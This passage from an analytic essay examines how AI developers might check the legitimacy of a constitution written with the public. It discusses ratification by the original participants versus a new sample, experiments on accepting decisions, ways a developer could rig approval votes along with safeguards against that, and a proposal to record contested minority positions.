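The two effects reported with figures are modest. People always had to choose between two options, so a gap of 4.1 points is roughly the difference between an option being chosen 48 and 52 percent of the time. But the results were nearly the same in all three countries, even though Ireland has used minipublics much more than the other two. People who had taken part in a minipublic were more open to giving minipublics binding power, but even they did not really favor it.

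These preferences suggest that outsiders would find a new sample more convincing than the original participants, because a developer can make it larger and recruit it at random. A developer that fills quotas from a panel of paid volunteers shouldn't call its sample random. But people also like clear majorities, and the original participants will often produce a clearer one because of the selection effect and their pride in their own work. An outsider who sees 88 percent approval from the original participants and 75 percent from a new sample may therefore be more impressed by the 88 percent, even though it is less reliable.

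Goldberg (2021), in *Just Advisory and Maximally Representative*, ran a similar experiment with 167 students at the University of Stuttgart. The students wanted citizen forums to have minimal authority and to be as representative as possible, but their judgments of legitimacy were also closely tied to what a forum recommended. If a developer announces a popular clause and then asks outsiders whether the process was legitimate, their answers will partly reflect how much they like the clause.

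Lafont discusses a study by James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien, who found that people were more likely to accept a citizens' assembly's decision if they saw its members as being like them, even after the researchers allowed for whether people liked the result. Respondents wanted the assembly to include people who shared the trait most relevant to the issue, but also members from the opposing camp. For AI principles, the relevant trait may be a person's attitude to AI. A new sample that matches the census but has too few people worried about AI could fail to reassure the outsiders who most need it.

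### Accepting a decision after losing

Hearing other people's reasons may also help outsiders accept a decision. Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested this on 181 Americans with work experience. Ninety of them first spent about 45 minutes telling an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on employment policy. A week later, they and 91 new recruits voted on three proposals, including a $30 minimum wage. After each vote, they saw a message saying that the decision had gone against them.

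Before they saw the decision, 86 of the 181 explored a chart of other participants arranged by their predicted support for the proposal. They had to open the profiles of at least one likely opponent, one likely supporter and one person in between. Each profile contained a short life story and recordings of the person describing relevant experiences.

Among people who had not given an interview, those who saw the chart trusted the outcome more, by 0.71 standard deviations, and felt they understood the decision better, by 0.77. These are fairly large effects for about ten minutes with a web page, if people spent that long on it. Those who saw the chart also reported more willingness to abide by the decision, but that effect was smaller and less certain. The chart had no clear effect on support for the policies, so it seems to have made an unwelcome outcome easier to accept without changing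 people's views of the policies.

The chart raised trust much less among people who had given an interview. Their gain was only about 0.18 standard deviations, which was 0.53 smaller than the newcomers' gain. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed people may have felt more invested in the process and reacted more negatively when they lost. If so, original participants may find it harder than newcomers to accept a clause they oppose. But the team recruited the newcomers separately, and the interviewed group included only people willing to return a week later, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

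None of these experiments tested whether outsiders respond differently to approval by a text's authors than to approval by newcomers. Fulay and colleagues come closest, but their participants judged decisions they had just voted on, not another group's approval.

A developer could make the comparison with 2,000 outsiders and one clause that many people dislike. It would tell a random 500 of them that 80 percent of the original participants had approved the clause, another 500 that 80 percent of a new sample had, and another 500 that 80 percent of each had. The last 500 would see the clause alone. Everyone would say whether they would accept the clause as a rule for a chatbot they had to use. The margin of error on the difference between any two groups would be about six percentage points. If the developer invented the 80 percent figures for the test, it should tell the outsiders afterwards.

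### When the developer runs its own check

Fulay and colleagues simulated the decisions in their experiment and selected the profiles on each person's chart so that the crowd appeared to lean against that person's view. This was a reasonable way to study how people react to losing, but it means that trust rose in a process whose results the organizers had fixed. A developer could likewise select the voices that outsiders hear, which should worry anyone who relies on outsiders' trust.

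It could also steer either check toward approval. In ratification, it could invite back only the participants who completed every stage, since they are probably the most satisfied. It could then ask them whether they like a clause instead of whether the clause matches what they said. With a new sample, it could leave the best objection out of the briefing, or keep recruiting samples until one of them approved.

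The last trick is surprisingly effective. Suppose that 58 percent of the public supports a clause and the developer has promised to adopt it only if 60 percent of a sample does. A random sample of 500 people will reach 60 percent by luck about 18 percent of the time. If the developer runs five samples and publishes only the best, its chance of success is:

1 − 0.82⁵ ≈ 63 percent

Nobody could detect this from the published result, because the people in the winning sample and their votes would be real.

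An outside organization could prevent much of this by recruiting both groups, preparing the briefing and counting the votes. An AI company has no body above it like Oregon's state commission, so it would probably have to do the hiring itself. A survey firm that hopes for more work has a reason to please its client, but the company could weaken that incentive by paying in full before the vote and giving the firm the right to publish any result. The company could also let some of its critics approve the questions.

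Before anyone votes, the developer should publish the exact question, the percentage of approval a clause needs to pass, the number of samples it will recruit and what it will do with a clause that fails. If it leaves any of these open, it could change them after seeing the votes. For instance, a clause that falls short of 60 percent approval on "Should the assistant follow this rule?" might pass on "Is this rule acceptable?"

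Published data would let outsiders check the rest. They would need the anonymous votes, the briefing, and the numbers of people who were invited and who dropped out. They might discover that most of the participants who opposed the original statement never returned to ratify the clause. A combination of age, religion and occupation can identify someone in a small group, so the outside organization may have to limit the most detailed records to researchers who agree to protect them.

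Even with these safeguards, the developer can choose which clauses to test. It might put 20 clauses about tone and politeness to an independent vote but decide for itself when a chatbot should report a user to the police. To prevent this, the outside organization would need the power to add clauses to the ballot.

Some outsiders may care a great deal about who runs the process. About 27.5 percent of the people in Goldberg and colleagues' survey distrusted politics but trusted their fellow citizens, and this group was more opposed than others to minipublics that a government organizes from the top down. People who distrust AI companies may feel the same way about a company-run vote, though the survey didn't cover companies.

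### A constitution that records disagreement

Even an honest vote has a losing side, and *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI constitution should include that side's position. The proposal is for models that a country develops for its own public, and the paper uses Denmark as its example.

One argument is that a constitution's authors cannot establish its legitimacy by themselves. It relies on Habermas's test of whether everyone affected could agree. Ratification by the original participants does not meet that standard. Neither does ratification by a new sample, although it includes people who did not help write the text.

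Under their proposal, a committee would discuss each provision and give it one of three labels. A provision is "settled" if the discussion ends without a serious objection. It is "underdetermined" if the constitution deliberately leaves the matter open, for instance because the laws of two countries conflict. It is "contested" if an identifiable group, rather than scattered individuals, still disagrees after an informed discussion, and the disagreement is about values rather than facts.

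For a contested provision, the constitution would include a main version and at least one minority version, all with equal standing, and record who supported each and why. The same committee would write them all, because Beltoft and colleagues fear that a separate body would draft the minority version badly. Developers would decide how a model should handle the disagreement. The model might present each view, use the main version by default, or refer the question to a person.

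If the committee marked the clause on medical advice as contested, the nurse could see that the developer had understood her objection, and she could read the reasons on the other side. This is closer to the justification that Lafont thinks a majority owes to the people it outvotes. Researchers could also look for groups whose position is repeatedly the minority version, which might show that somebody had captured the process.

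Both of the developer's checks could help fill in these entries. The original participants who opposed a clause could say whether the minority version states their view correctly, and a new sample could show whether members of a group such as women or nurses tend to disagree with others about the clause. Neither check could show that people would still disagree after a long discussion unless it included such a discussion.

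Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that too many contested clauses would make a constitution unclear. To limit how many clauses are labeled contested, they would require anyone requesting the label to show that the clause meets the criteria.

They have tested the process only in a computer simulation. In it, 1,000 citizens proposed provisions and challenged existing ones, and a committee of 50 voted on the results. Half the committee's seats went to developers and half to randomly chosen citizens. The team counted a run as successful if at least 90 percent of the adopted provisions were harmless, and called the process robust if at least 95 percent of runs succeeded.

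By this measure, the process could withstand up to 55 percent of citizens trying to insert harmful provisions, or up to 80 percent flooding the committee with false claims of disagreement. Those claims did little to make the document harmful, but they created a huge backlog. There was a backlog even when every citizen was honest, because the committee could handle only 20 items per round, and about 23 percent of harmless proposals never made it into the document.

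These results depend on the assumption that every developer on the committee is honest. When at least three-quarters of the citizens acted in bad faith, a committee with three-quarters of its seats reserved for developers still produced an almost entirely harmless constitution. With a quarter reserved, nearly everything the committee adopted was harmful. Beltoft and colleagues note that reserving more seats for developers leaves citizens with less real power.

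The simulation therefore can't show whether the process would protect the public from a developer that wants to steer it. The team's own voting rates suggest that it would not. In the model, a dishonest member votes for a harmful provision 95 percent of the time, and an honest member does so by mistake 15 percent of the time. If all 25 developers were dishonest and all 25 citizens were honest, a harmful provision would receive on average:

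25 × 0.95 + 25 × 0.15 = 27.5 votes

It needs only 25 to pass. The model also gives every provision a hidden label marking it as harmful or not, but people who disagree about a real clause often disagree about whether it is harmful. Beltoft and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the probabilities they assumed, and that they have not tried the process with real people or trained a model on its output.

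They also warn of "participation washing", in which a committee collects citizens' views and then ignores them. They consider this hard to prevent by design and can only urge developers to take the contributions seriously. Outsiders seem to notice whether anyone acts on a minipublic's advice. In a Belgian experiment that Goldberg and colleagues cite, people saw a decision as more legitimate when the authorities adopted a minipublic's recommendations. The nurse would have more reason to believe a developer that had already dropped a clause it wanted because an independent sample rejected the clause.
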